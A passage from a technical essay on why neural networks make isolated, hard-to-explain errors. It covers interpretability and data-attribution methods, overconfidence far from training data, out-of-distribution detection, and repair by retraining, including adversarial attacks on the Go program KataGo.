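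Earlier examples show that we can have one of these without the others. We know exactly what the hand-built network with the narrow hump computes, but no training data produced it. If someone labels a frog photograph "ship" and the network fits that label, we know which example is responsible, but not which weights fit it or how far the errors extend around it. Knowing that AlexNet tends to miss cars in the middle of the road lets us predict further errors, but we can only guess how the training data produced that tendency.

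### Putting named concepts inside the planner

A machine-learning planner turns data from cameras and laser scanners into an internal summary of the surroundings, then chooses a path for the car. The Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, sits between those two steps and converts the summary into values for named concepts, such as "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner must use those concepts to choose the path. MIT News, in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, reports that the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled driving scenes and designed it to imitate the original planner's decisions. Tomov (2026), a senior author of the study who works at Motional, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that CW-Net's driving performance in benchmarks was within 1% of that of leading planners.

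The car's path depends on the concepts, so the high value for "approaching stopped vehicle" contributed to the stop. The researchers call such an explanation causally faithful, whereas a plausible explanation made up afterward may not identify what caused the stop.

The guarantee covers only the step from the concepts to the path. CW-Net can't explain why the concept was active when no stopped vehicle was there. Tomov attributes this to the planner's past training data, but that explanation probably applies to almost any learned error. Finding the responsible examples would require a different method.

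The concept names are also less reliable than the word "faithful" suggests. The Rundown AI, in *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, reports that the study's supplementary results show errors in how CW-Net classifies concepts, so a value can control the car exactly as promised and still have a misleading name.

A second case involved a cyclist. The car always stopped in time, so the safety driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist, but the bicycle concept was almost inactive. A weak concept classifier could have produced the same low value, but further analysis showed that the planner's path would have led to a collision and that a separate emergency system had stopped the car.

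The car also kept stopping near a passenger pick-up area, where the value for "close to another vehicle" was high. According to the Czech news site Centrum.cz, once the driver changed the car's position relative to the parked cars, the value fell and the car drove on. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because moving the car changes more than one thing in the scene.

The researchers also tested CW-Net with experts and lay people, who watched recordings of the car and received differing amounts of information about the concepts. According to Centrum.cz, the explanations helped most when the car's behaviour contradicted people's first intuition. MIT News reports that the explanations also significantly improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour in situations recorded on Las Vegas roads. It is less clear whether a driver could use the explanations in time. According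 to The Rundown AI, the project's page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept tested on one type of planner, and acknowledges that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities.

### Tracing an error to one feature

CW-Net needs people to choose the concepts in advance. Another approach starts from the features that a network has already learned and tries to make the last step simple enough to read. In most image classifiers, the last layer gives each class a score by multiplying a few thousand features by weights and adding up the results. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the features of ResNet-50 and replaced this layer with one in which most weights are zero. In its simplest form, their method chooses weights β that minimise

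(1/2N) ‖Xβ + β₀ − y‖² + λ [ ½(1 − α)‖β‖₂² + α‖β‖₁ ]

where X contains the features of N examples and y the targets. The first part measures how badly the weights fit the data. The second penalises large weights, and its last term, the sum of their absolute values, pushes many of them to exactly zero.

With a sparse layer, each ImageNet class needed only 20 to 30 features instead of 2,048, and accuracy fell from 74.03% to 72.24%. In a test of whether people could understand the result, annotators saw pictures of five features of a hidden class, with their weights, and chose which of three photographs the model would match best with that class. They chose correctly 63% of the time for the sparse layer and 36% for the ordinary one, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

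In over 30% of the sparse model's errors, setting a single feature to zero corrected the answer. Annotators, who didn't know the correct or predicted label, judged that the wrong class's top feature was present in about 71% of the misclassified pictures they saw, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature. The model mistook one object for maracas, apparently because it had red tips. If the annotated pictures are typical, about a fifth of all the errors can be corrected by setting to zero a single feature that people can also see in the picture.

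An error can have several causes even when removing one feature fixes it. Suppose the correct class scores 5.0, while the wrong class scores 5.2 from three features that contribute 2.0, 1.7 and 1.5. Removing any one of the three corrects the answer, so there is no reason to call one of them the cause rather than the others. Narrow errors will often be like this. The sparse model is also a different classifier from the original network, so an explanation of its errors may not apply to the network people use.

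In the same study, Wong and colleagues noticed that the sparse layer of a model that rates comments as toxic treated words for religions and other identities as strong evidence against toxicity, and they predicted that adding such a word would hide real toxicity. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse model had classified correctly changed its classification to "non-toxic" 74.4% of the time, and the ordinary model classified 62.2% of the same altered comments as non-toxic. Here, explaining the computation did lead to a description that predicted new errors, but only because the feature happened to have a meaning that the researchers could put into words and test.

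### Tracing an error to parts of the network

The cause of an error may lie much earlier than the last layer. Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, looked for the responsible filters, which are small groups of weights that respond to patterns such as edges or textures. For a misclassified picture, they calculated how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, ignoring whether it would rise or fall. They averaged these values over each filter to get its saliency s. Some filters have high values for almost every picture, so they compared each with its usual value:

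ŝ = (s − μ)/σ

where μ and σ are the filter's mean and standard deviation over the ImageNet validation pictures. A high ŝ marks a filter that matters unusually much for this picture.

Switching off the 100 highest-ranked filters reduced the network's confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters, so the ranking does find filters that contribute to errors. But switching filters off corrected at most 12% of the errors, with about 30 filters off. Switching off more corrected fewer pictures, because the same filters also help the network recognise things.

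Errors with similar rankings also looked alike. For example, one group contained a Great Pyrenees mislabelled as a kuvasz, another large white dog, along with other confusions of the two breeds in either direction. This is partly a result of the calculation. With the usual loss, the gradient calculation starts at the output with the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. Two pictures with the same correct and predicted labels therefore start from nearly the same values. Swapping the two labels only reverses the signs, which the method ignores.

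In a more informative example, a network confused beagles and basset hounds. Levin and colleagues noticed that the confused pictures were taken from above or left out the dog's legs, which hid the difference in leg length. That description could be useful, but people came up with it by looking at the pictures after the algorithm had grouped them. Testing it would require photographing more beagles from above.

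### Tracing an error to the training data

Attributing an error to training data means predicting what would have happened without some of it. If f(x; S) is the network's output for input x after training on a dataset S, the effect of one example z is

f(x; S) − f(x; S without z)

Directly measuring the effect of removing each training example would take a separate training run for each one, which is impractical for a dataset of millions. Data attribution methods estimate the effect instead. Statisticians have long had an accurate method, the influence function, for models whose loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys). The loss of a neural network is not convex, and Chen, Golubovic and colleagues write in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) that methods efficient enough for large networks often predict the effect of removing data poorly.

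In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) claim nearly optimal estimates of how training examples affect a network's predictions. Their method gives every training example a weight of 1, then calculates how the trained network's output would change if each weight changed slightly, by differentiating through every step of training. Each prediction needs its own run of this calculation, so explaining 1,000 errors takes 1,000 runs. Chen and colleagues propose two methods that estimate the effects on many predictions from a small number of such calculations, and report that both perform well against existing methods.

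The calculated derivative exactly describes the effect of a slight change in an example's weight, but removing the example reduces its weight from 1 to 0. Suppose the training set contains two copies of a frog photograph, both labelled "ship", and only removing both corrects the error. Neither copy has much effect by itself, so a method that adds up individual effects could overlook both.

Even an accurate estimate applies to only one training run. If the error moves from one run to the next, like the patches Somepalli and colleagues found, removing the examples responsible for it in one run might produce an error somewhere else.

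### When does a description predict further errors?

An explanation such as "the network fails on wet roads at night" would satisfy most engineers, because they could collect more such pictures or keep the system off those roads. Algorithms that sort errors into groups are supposed to help people write these explanations. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson and colleagues (2023) tested how people interpret the groups. They found that a description could fit most of the pictures in a group even though the model did not do badly across all the pictures that fit it. Different people also formed different hypotheses from the same group.

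The first result follows from the difference between two probabilities:

P(error | description) = P(description | error) × P(error) / P(description)

A description can fit most of a network's errors and still be a poor predictor of them. Suppose a network gets 2% of all pictures wrong, and 90% of those errors are on pictures taken at night. If 30% of all pictures were taken at night, the error rate among them is 0.9 × 0.02 / 0.3, or 6%, so the network gets 94% of the night pictures right. Johnson and colleagues warn researchers not to judge their algorithms by how many pictures in a group match a common description.

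Isolated regions make errors much harder to explain, because an ordinary description of an error, such as the car that Inception-v3 missed, also fits the neighbouring pictures that the network got right. To test a description fairly, researchers would fix its wording first, then collect new pictures that fit it and others that narrowly don't, and compare the network's error rates on the two groups.

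### Proving that a whole area gets one answer

Labels written by people are vague at the edges, and a logical formula is not. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, define a space explanation of a class c as a formula φ for which

φ(x) ⇒ κ(x) = c for every input x

where κ(x) is the network's answer. Every input that satisfies the formula therefore gets the answer c, including inputs that nobody has tested.

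To find such a formula, they start from a single input that the network assigns to c. They write one statement that fixes each feature at its value for that input, and a second that describes the network and requires any answer except c. A solver proves that the two statements contradict each other. Craig interpolation then extracts from the proof a formula that follows from the first statement and still contradicts the second. This formula usually allows the features to vary, so it covers an area around the original input.

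The hand-built network with two inputs shows what this could provide. It gives the wrong answer, "no", at (0.51, 0.51), and the exact formula for the area around that point is

|x − 0.51| + |y − 0.51| < 0.005

This is the diamond described earlier. Older methods give each feature its own interval, so they can describe only rectangles, and the largest rectangle inside the diamond covers half of it. To cover the rest, the formula has to relate x to y. It shows which inputs get the answer "no", but not what the correct answer is or why the network has a diamond there.

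Labbaf and colleagues tried the method on small networks. For a heart-attack model with 13 inputs and 50 hidden units, a typical explanation took 0.04 seconds to compute and contained 51 inequalities. Exhaustive simplification cut this to about 4 inequalities in one version, but took 17 seconds. Except in one version that left every pixel fixed, explanations for a digit classifier with 200 hidden units contained from 209 to more than 67,000 inequalities, depending on the algorithm. Attempts to simplify the complete formulas that let the pixels vary timed out. Running time also rose sharply with more layers. The researchers describe the unsimplified formulas as too complicated to read, and leave finding the reasons for clusters of misclassifications to future work.

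### Do some regions have no short explanation?

These tools often fail, possibly because some error regions have no short explanation. A counting argument makes this plausible. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of right and wrong answers on a 1,000-question test, but fewer than 2²⁰¹ descriptions of up to 200 bits, so almost every pattern has no description that short. This doesn't show that real networks have such errors, because training doesn't pick patterns at random.

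A lone error can also be described very briefly. Picking out one of 1,000 sampled scenes takes about 10 bits, and "within 0.01 of this point" may correctly predict further errors next to it. But such a description would probably fail as soon as someone changed the car model or the road. The suspicion is more interesting if it means that no short description of the region also holds in scenes that weren't used to find it.

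The failures of existing tools are weak evidence that a region has no short explanation. Nearly 70% of the sparse model's errors had no single-feature fix, but an error with two causes can lack such a fix and still have a short explanation. In the three-feature layer described earlier, suppose the network detects the first feature only when its reading is above 0.6. When all three features are fully active, the reading is 0, and removing either of the other two raises it only to 0.5. No single removal corrects the error, yet "another feature is fully active" explains it completely. A long formula is also weak evidence, because it may have a shorter equivalent, as when 51 inequalities about heart attacks were reduced to 4.

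A more convincing test would start with errors whose causes are known. Researchers could plant wrong labels or misleading patterns in the training data, check that their tools recover them, and then apply the same tools to errors that arose naturally. If the tools found nearly all the planted causes but hardly any causes of the natural errors, that would be evidence that many natural errors have no short explanation of the kinds the tools can find. If researchers fixed a description of a region in advance and it then predicted errors in new scenes, that would be evidence against this conclusion for that region.

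An easier check is to train several copies of the network from different random starting weights and show each one the scene with the car that Inception-v3 missed. If most of the copies missed the car, it would be worth looking for a description. If only one did, even a complete account of its weights would be little help in predicting where the next copy will fail.

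## What do networks do outside their training distribution?

Training adjusts a network only to reduce its errors on the training examples, apart from any penalty on large weights. This also determines the network's answers very close to those examples, but hardly restricts them further away.

Take a network with one input x, and suppose all the training examples lie between 0 and 1, where the correct output is x. Both of these functions fit every example exactly:

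f(x) = x

g(x) = x − 3 relu(x − 1)

At x = 2, the first outputs 2 and the second outputs −1. Both have zero training error, so the architecture and training procedure determine which function results. The unit relu(x − 1) is off for every training example, so its gradient is zero and gradient descent never changes its weights. They keep their random starting values, which affect the output beyond x = 1. Weight decay would gradually shrink them and move the network towards f.

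An input can be unfamiliar in three ways. It may fall into a gap within the range of the data, such as a blue car by day when the training set has only red cars by day and blue cars by night. It may show a familiar object under new conditions, such as a road in fog or the overturned vehicles described earlier. Or it may belong to none of the network's classes, like a letter shown to a digit classifier. The first two kinds of input have a correct label, so they belong to the error set if the network misclassifies them. A letter has no correct label among the ten digits, so a digit classifier would ideally assign low confidence to all of them.

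### Confidence far from the data

Most classifiers convert their scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The confidence in class k is

e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + e^(f₂) + … + e^(f_K))

where f₁ to f_K are the scores of the K classes. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a ReLU network's confidence in some class approaches 1 along almost every ray that leads away from the origin.

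The proof multiplies an input x by a growing number a, which moves it outwards along a ray. A ReLU network has a finite number of linear pieces, and each piece is convex, so a ray that has left one can't return to it. The ray must therefore eventually enter a piece that it never leaves. From then on, every score changes at a constant rate:

f_k(ax) = s_k a + c_k

The class with the largest slope s_k pulls ahead of the others, and its lead keeps growing.

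Suppose there are two classes with scores 0.2a and 0.1a. The confidence in the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.1a))

which is 0.73 at a = 10 and 0.99995 at a = 100. The first score is twice the second at both points, but softmax depends on the difference between them, which has grown from 1 to 10.

The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, ReLU or leaky ReLU units, and optionally max or average pooling. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights in any of the linear pieces. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak because a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it. "Almost every" excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the largest slope.

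The theorem usually doesn't apply to transformers. Most of them rescale their activations to a standard size before calculating the final scores, so the scores can't grow without limit. Their confidence can still be very high, but the theorem doesn't imply that it approaches 1.

A common correction for overconfidence divides all the scores by a constant T, called the temperature. This doesn't solve the problem, because the network still reaches a confidence of 0.99995, at a = 100T instead of a = 100.

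The RBF networks described earlier, whose units respond only near particular points, do the opposite. Hein and colleagues prove that the confidence in each of K classes is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) ln( A / ln(1 + Kε) )

Here γ sets how quickly a unit's response fades with distance, and A measures the differences between the classes' weights. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, the RBF network gives every class a confidence between 9% and 11% at any input at least 2.7 away from all the training examples. An RBF network and a ReLU network could fit the same examples equally well, so their architectures explain why the RBF network is uncertain far from those examples and the ReLU network is confident.

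### How far away is "far"?

The theorem doesn't directly apply to pictures, because pixel values can't go above 1. Hein and colleagues took images of uniform random noise and multiplied all the pixel values in each by an increasing factor until a network was 99.9% confident in some class. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. Multiplying by 1.5 puts about a third of the values in a noise image above 1, and multiplying by 28.1 puts 96% of them above 1.

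So the networks reached this level of confidence on inputs that mostly weren't valid images. But when the researchers cut every value above 1 back to 1, the networks still gave at least 98.7% of the resulting images a confidence above 95%. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, these images are mostly white with some coloured specks. A network can be very confident about a meaningless image even within the permitted range, where the theorem doesn't guarantee high confidence.

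Fooling images are images that people can't recognise but that a network classifies with high confidence. *Deep neural networks are easily fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015), which Hein and colleagues cite, reports examples. Hein and colleagues produced similar images by starting with smoothed noise and changing each pixel value by up to 0.3 to raise the network's confidence. The average confidence of ordinarily trained networks rounded to 100% on all four datasets they used, although the altered images still had no structure resembling the training pictures.

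### Different pictures with the same activations

A ReLU network can also be confidently wrong because one of its layers maps different inputs to the same activations. Suppose a layer has two units, relu(x) and relu(y − 1). Every input with x = 0.5 and y ≤ 1 produces the activations 0.5 and 0. All later layers receive the same numbers for these inputs, so the network gives them the same output, however far apart they are.

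*Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets* (Li, Zhang and Malik, 2019) describes feature collisions, in which different inputs produce the same activations. If a layer has d inputs and N of its units are on, with N less than d, the inputs that produce exactly the same activations form a convex set in a space of at least d − N dimensions. The paper's MNIST classifier had 784 inputs and 256 units in its first hidden layer. Even with every unit on, the input can change in at least 528 independent directions without affecting that layer's activations, ignoring the limits on pixel values. Any layer with fewer outputs than inputs loses information in this way. ReLU loses more because it outputs zero for every negative input.

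The researchers adjusted an image of one digit until it produced nearly the same activations in the first hidden layer as a particular 7. They made five such images, none of which looked like a 7, and blended them in random proportions to make 2,000 more. The network labelled every blend a 7 with a confidence that rounded to 1.

Another test, on the older ImageNet network VGG-16, used pictures built from patches of real photographs so that people would notice the differences. The blends started with a church and matched the activations of a photograph of a cleaver. VGG-16 labelled all 2,000 blends "cleaver" with an average confidence of 80%, compared with 99.9% for the cleaver photograph. The confidence could differ because the activations matched only approximately.

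Training on more data would change the weights and might shrink these sets, but Li and colleagues argue that it generally can't remove them, because they result from the activation function. They found such sets near nearly every picture they tried, so these errors are common and extensive in input space, even though ordinary testing is unlikely to include the misclassified pictures.

### Familiar objects without their usual details

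In a study published in *iScience* in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks on pictures of familiar objects under new conditions, such as a cat's silhouette. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, the researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture such as fur. A third kind was filled with many small copies of objects, which kept the details but destroyed the usual outline.

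No network succeeded and failed in fully the same pattern as people, and the networks did worse than people when they had only the silhouette to go on. In a further experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of objects and animals with small crosses. People still named the objects and animals easily, but most of the networks failed, giving answers such as "crossword puzzle", "window grid" and "chain mail". Networks trained on pictures with accompanying text were generally more like people than the other networks were, but not when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only clue.

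"Crossword puzzle" isn't an absurd description of a grid of crosses, and it counts as an error only because the task is to name the outline. The failure is also easy to predict, since anyone who knows about it can make more examples by filling other outlines. This predictability makes it very different from Inception-v3's isolated failure to recognize a car.

Researchers dispute whether these failures come from a general preference for texture. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* describes tests in which an object had the shape of one class and the texture of another. Without shading or other depth cues, five leading networks named the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. People got 87% right when told to name the shape and 56% when told to name the texture. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the networks received no instruction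 and had to divide their answers between the two. But even counting both kinds of answer as correct, the networks' total was about 61%, well below people's 87% for shape.

Networks respond differently when a clue is removed than when two clues conflict. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) found that ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy with texture suppressed and 83% with overall shape suppressed, so it used both to a similar extent. An older study, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, concluded that such networks detect short edges and how neighbouring edges relate, but not how they all fit together. A reliance on local edges would explain why a network can do without texture but still fail on a silhouette filled with crosses, which add thousands of misleading edges.

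Newer networks do better on many other altered pictures. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* reports that recent vision transformers and CoCa, a model trained on images and text, matched or exceeded human accuracy in its tests. The weakness with silhouettes therefore doesn't show that current networks fail under new conditions in general.

### Can a network signal that an input is unfamiliar?

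The simplest detector accepts a network's answer if the network's confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise rejects the answer or passes it to a person. Hein and colleagues measured how well this works for networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of ordinary test pictures.

They also tried to lower the confidence on unfamiliar inputs by adding noise images to the training. For each noise image z, the method finds the image u within 0.3 of it per pixel on which the network is most confident, and adds this penalty to the usual loss:

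max over u near z of log(highest class confidence at u)

The penalty is lowest when the network assigns every class the same probability. Training with this penalty hardly changed the error rate on ordinary test pictures (8.44%, compared with 8.87% without it). The table shows its effect on other inputs.

| Input | Mean confidence, ordinary training | Accepted | Mean confidence, noise training | Accepted |
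|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 80.0% | 78.3% | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 71.5% | 76.4% | 71.1% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 81.8% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 100.0% | 11.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial examples | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% | 59.0% |

Noise training worked very well on noise and also helped with house numbers, but it made almost no difference on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of 100 other classes. Some of these overlap with the original ten, so a confident answer is sometimes reasonable. Gorbett and Blanchard removed 26 of the 100 classes from their own tests for this reason in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*. Even so, the result suggests that training a network to be less confident far from the data does little to lower its confidence on unfamiliar pictures that resemble the training set.

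Noise training also doesn't remove the problem the theorem describes. On MNIST, it raised the median multiplier for 99.9% confidence from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵, but on CIFAR-100 the multiplier stayed at 9.9.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random familiar input gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 0.856 on CIFAR-100 pictures but 0.034 on adversarial examples, because it was almost always more confident about an adversarial example than about an unaltered picture.

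An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately, usually from different random starting weights. Where the training data don't determine the answer, each network's output still depends partly on its starting weights, so disagreement between the networks is a sign of unfamiliar input. If three of five networks give "truck" 100% confidence and the other two give "ship" 100%, the average confidence in "truck" is only 60%. But disagreement can't reveal errors that all the networks share, and the 12 averaged maxout networks described earlier shared most of theirs.

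Distance-based detectors compare an input's activations with those of the training examples. In a simple version, each class has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every activation z, and the detector calculates

d² = ((z₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((z₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)² + …

The detector rejects the input if its distance d is large for every class. Gorbett and Blanchard describe a related method called OpenMax, which uses the mean activations of each class to estimate the probability that an input belongs to none of them. They also cite an attack called LOTS, which defeats OpenMax by altering an image until its activations resemble those of a known class. Feature collisions cause the same problem. An image of a church whose activations nearly match those of a cleaver image will be about as close to the cleaver class as the cleaver image is, unless the detector also uses earlier layers or the pixels.

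Gorbett and Blanchard's own detector is a linear classifier trained to separate correctly classified pictures from four kinds of error: unfamiliar classes, adversarial examples, corrupted pictures and ordinary misclassifications. Its inputs are the activations of a network's last hidden layer and the network's class probabilities, sorted from highest to lowest. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.973 for a CIFAR-10 network and 0.941 for an ImageNet one.

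Those scores probably overstate how useful the detector would be in practice. It was trained on the same kinds of error it had to detect, and Gorbett and Blanchard expect an attack on the last hidden layer to defeat it. They also used equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, although errors are much rarer in real use. Suppose a detector flags 95% of errors and 10% of correct answers. Among 10,000 pictures with 50 errors, it would flag about 48 errors and 995 correct answers, so more than 95% of its alarms would be false.

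These measurements come from older image classifiers, and current detectors may score higher. A higher score on unfamiliar classes or noise would still be weak evidence about errors on familiar inputs, which are the errors most relevant to isolated regions.

### Why errors among familiar inputs can go unnoticed

The one-input network built by hand earlier shows how an enclosed error can go undetected by both a confidence threshold and a distance check. If its training examples were at 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 1, all with the correct answer "yes", the network would give each of them a score of 1, so its training error would be zero. The dip around 0.51 would lie between the examples at 0.50 and 0.52.

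If s is the score, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Outside the dip, the score is 1 and the network answers "yes" with 73% confidence. At the bottom of the dip, the score is −1 and it answers "no" with the same confidence. No confidence threshold can therefore accept the correct answers and reject the wrong one at the bottom of the dip.

A threshold would reject the errors near the edge of the region, because the score passes through zero there. With a threshold of 70%, the detector would reject about 85% of the wrong inputs and accept the 15% in the middle. If the dip were ten times as steep, the detector would accept more than 95% of the wrong inputs.

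Checking how far an input is from the training data doesn't help either. The input 0.51 is 0.01 from the nearest training example, but so are 0.49 and 0.53, which the network gets right. A limit strict enough to reject 0.51 would reject every other midpoint too. The car that Inception-v3 missed raises the same problem. The picture was computer-generated and therefore somewhat unlike the photographs in ImageNet, but so were the neighbouring pictures in which the network detected the car.

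An ensemble is more likely to detect the error. If the dip were an accident of one training run, most of the other networks would output "yes" at 0.51, and the disagreement would expose it. Ensembles are therefore the most promising of these methods for errors that change location between training runs, although running several networks takes more computation than running one.

A mislabelled training example can defeat all three methods. Suppose again that someone labels a frog photograph "ship". Every network that fits the whole training set will classify this photograph as a ship, usually with high confidence, so the members of the ensemble will agree. The photograph is at distance zero from a training example, and its activations in the last hidden layer probably lie among those of real ships. A new photograph close enough to it may also defeat all three methods. Comparing the network's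 answer with the labels of several nearby training examples could expose the error, but only if the distance measure places the photograph among the other frogs.

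## Does fixing the errors found make the component reliable?

Suppose a calendar program treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. It is right about every year from 1901 to 2099 but wrong about 2100. When someone reports the error, a programmer can look up the rule (a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400) and correct one line. This also fixes 2200 and 2300, which nobody had reported. Software engineers use the term "failure region" for the set of inputs on which a fault makes a program fail. Here one correction removes the whole region because all the failures come from the same one-line mistake.

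Engineers can change a neural network's weights until it classifies a reported input correctly, but the change may leave most of the error region in place or cause errors elsewhere. The network has no faulty line of code that they could correct instead.

### Patching one point

The hand-built network with one input is wrong between 0.505 and 0.515, and its score at 0.51 is −1. Suppose a test finds the error at 0.51, and engineers add three ReLU units that raise the score by 2 at that point and leave it unchanged at inputs more than 0.001 away. The score at 0.51 is now 1, so the network passes the test. But the patch corrects only the inputs within 0.00056 of 0.51. The network is still wrong on 89% of the original interval, and there are now two isolated regions of error instead of one.

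A better repair reduces the factor of 200 in the score to 50. The score then never falls below 0.5, and a verifier can prove that the network is right for every input from 0 to 1. The proof is possible because the correct answer is known for the whole range. We have no formula for which pictures show a car, so a provable repair of an image classifier can cover a list of pictures and perhaps small changes to them, but not every picture of a car.

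### Retraining on the errors found

The usual repair is to add the misclassified inputs to the training set, with their correct labels, and train again. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia tried this on the cow detector described earlier (*Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, 2018). The retrained network classified about 92% of the 200 held-out pictures correctly, compared with 95% before. That difference is only about six pictures, so it may be due to chance.

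After retraining, the car in the driving simulator still hit the obstacle in an arrangement chosen to cause a failure, but at a lower speed. This suggests that the network detected the obstacle earlier and the car braked sooner. Retraining therefore made the system somewhat safer, although the accuracy figure does not reflect this improvement.

The researchers probably added only nine or ten pictures. They describe the added pictures as the test pictures that the original network got wrong, and 5% of the 200 test pictures is ten. The accuracies they report for this set (0, 0.11, 0.67, 0.77 and 0.89) are all close to multiples of one ninth, as they would be if it contained nine pictures. Adding so few pictures to a training set of 800 is a weak test of whether retraining works. The added pictures also can no longer be used for testing, because the network has been trained on them.

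Dreossi and colleagues also changed the loss function so that training would concentrate on confident mistakes. For a picture with correct label l, the loss was

max(0, k + highest confidence in a wrong class − confidence in l)

With k = −0.1, training penalises a mistake only if the wrong class leads by more than 0.1. The resulting network got 89% of the earlier errors right, compared with 11% or less when k was close to zero. But its accuracy on the original test set was only 50%, no better than guessing between two equally common classes. Its average log-loss there was 0.70, about the same as the 0.69 scored by a network that always gives both classes a probability of 50%. It had apparently learned almost nothing about cows, and may have done well on the earlier errors by giving one answer more often than the other.

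Retraining can also shift the weak point. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a decoder, a network that works out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. An attacking program trained by trial and error made the decoder fail in 91.2% of attempts. After the researchers retrained the decoder on attacks, the same program succeeded in 16.2% of attempts, but accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from about 96% to 94.5%.

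The researchers then trained a new attacking program against the repaired decoder. Successful attacks at the old weak point fell from 36,610 to 1,339, but most of the new program's successes came from a point the first program had not exploited. The 16.2% figure therefore measures protection against an attacker trained against the old decoder.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

The longest series of repairs and new attacks concerns KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. It learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and with a deep enough search it plays far better than any person.

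In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Amateur players could beat this attacker, so its wins did not come from general skill at Go.

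The researchers blocked the trick with a fixed rule that stops KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result. They then trained another attacker against the protected version, and it found an unrelated weakness. The new attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, because KataGo did not detect the danger in time. Human experts learned to beat KataGo in the same way.

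KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games (0.08% at first) from hand-written positions containing such rings. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website with the researchers' results, reports that a May 2023 version with this training won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original attacker, even without search.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against KataGo's later versions and against two defences of their own. One defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and retraining KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of network. The table shows the new attackers' results, including those of the attacker that Wang and colleagues trained after adding their rule. The third column gives the amount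 of search in visits (roughly, positions examined per move).

| Defence | New attacker's wins | Visits per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against passing too early | 95.7% | 4,096 |
| Training from hand-written ring positions, December 2023 | 91% with a new trick, 65% with a new ring attack | 512 and 4,096 |
| The same with newer attacks added, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 81% with one ring attack, 42% with another | 512 and 65,536 |
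| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The new attack on the December 2023 version of KataGo, which did not involve rings, led it to give away two stones for no benefit. The rule against repeating a position then stopped KataGo from recapturing.

After each of the nine rounds of retraining against ring attacks, KataGo usually beat all the attackers it had already met, as long as it searched at least a little. Each new attacker still used a ring, but changed its size, its position or the stones inside it. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against once they understand the danger. KataGo's training fixed its weakness to particular variants but did not produce a general rule that covered the next one.

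The repairs did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the new ring attack on the December 2023 version won 65% of games at 4,096 visits but 27% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against a fixed attack takes much less computation than finding a new one. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. They suggest that a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually produce a secure program, but they haven't shown this.

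In Go, unlike in most uses of a network, an opponent can steer the game towards a weakness. Ordinary players hardly ever did so before the attack became known, and KataGo's record against them was superhuman. No opponent arranges the road to fool a car, so the attackers' win rates don't estimate how often a network in a car would make errors.

### How many pictures remain vulnerable?

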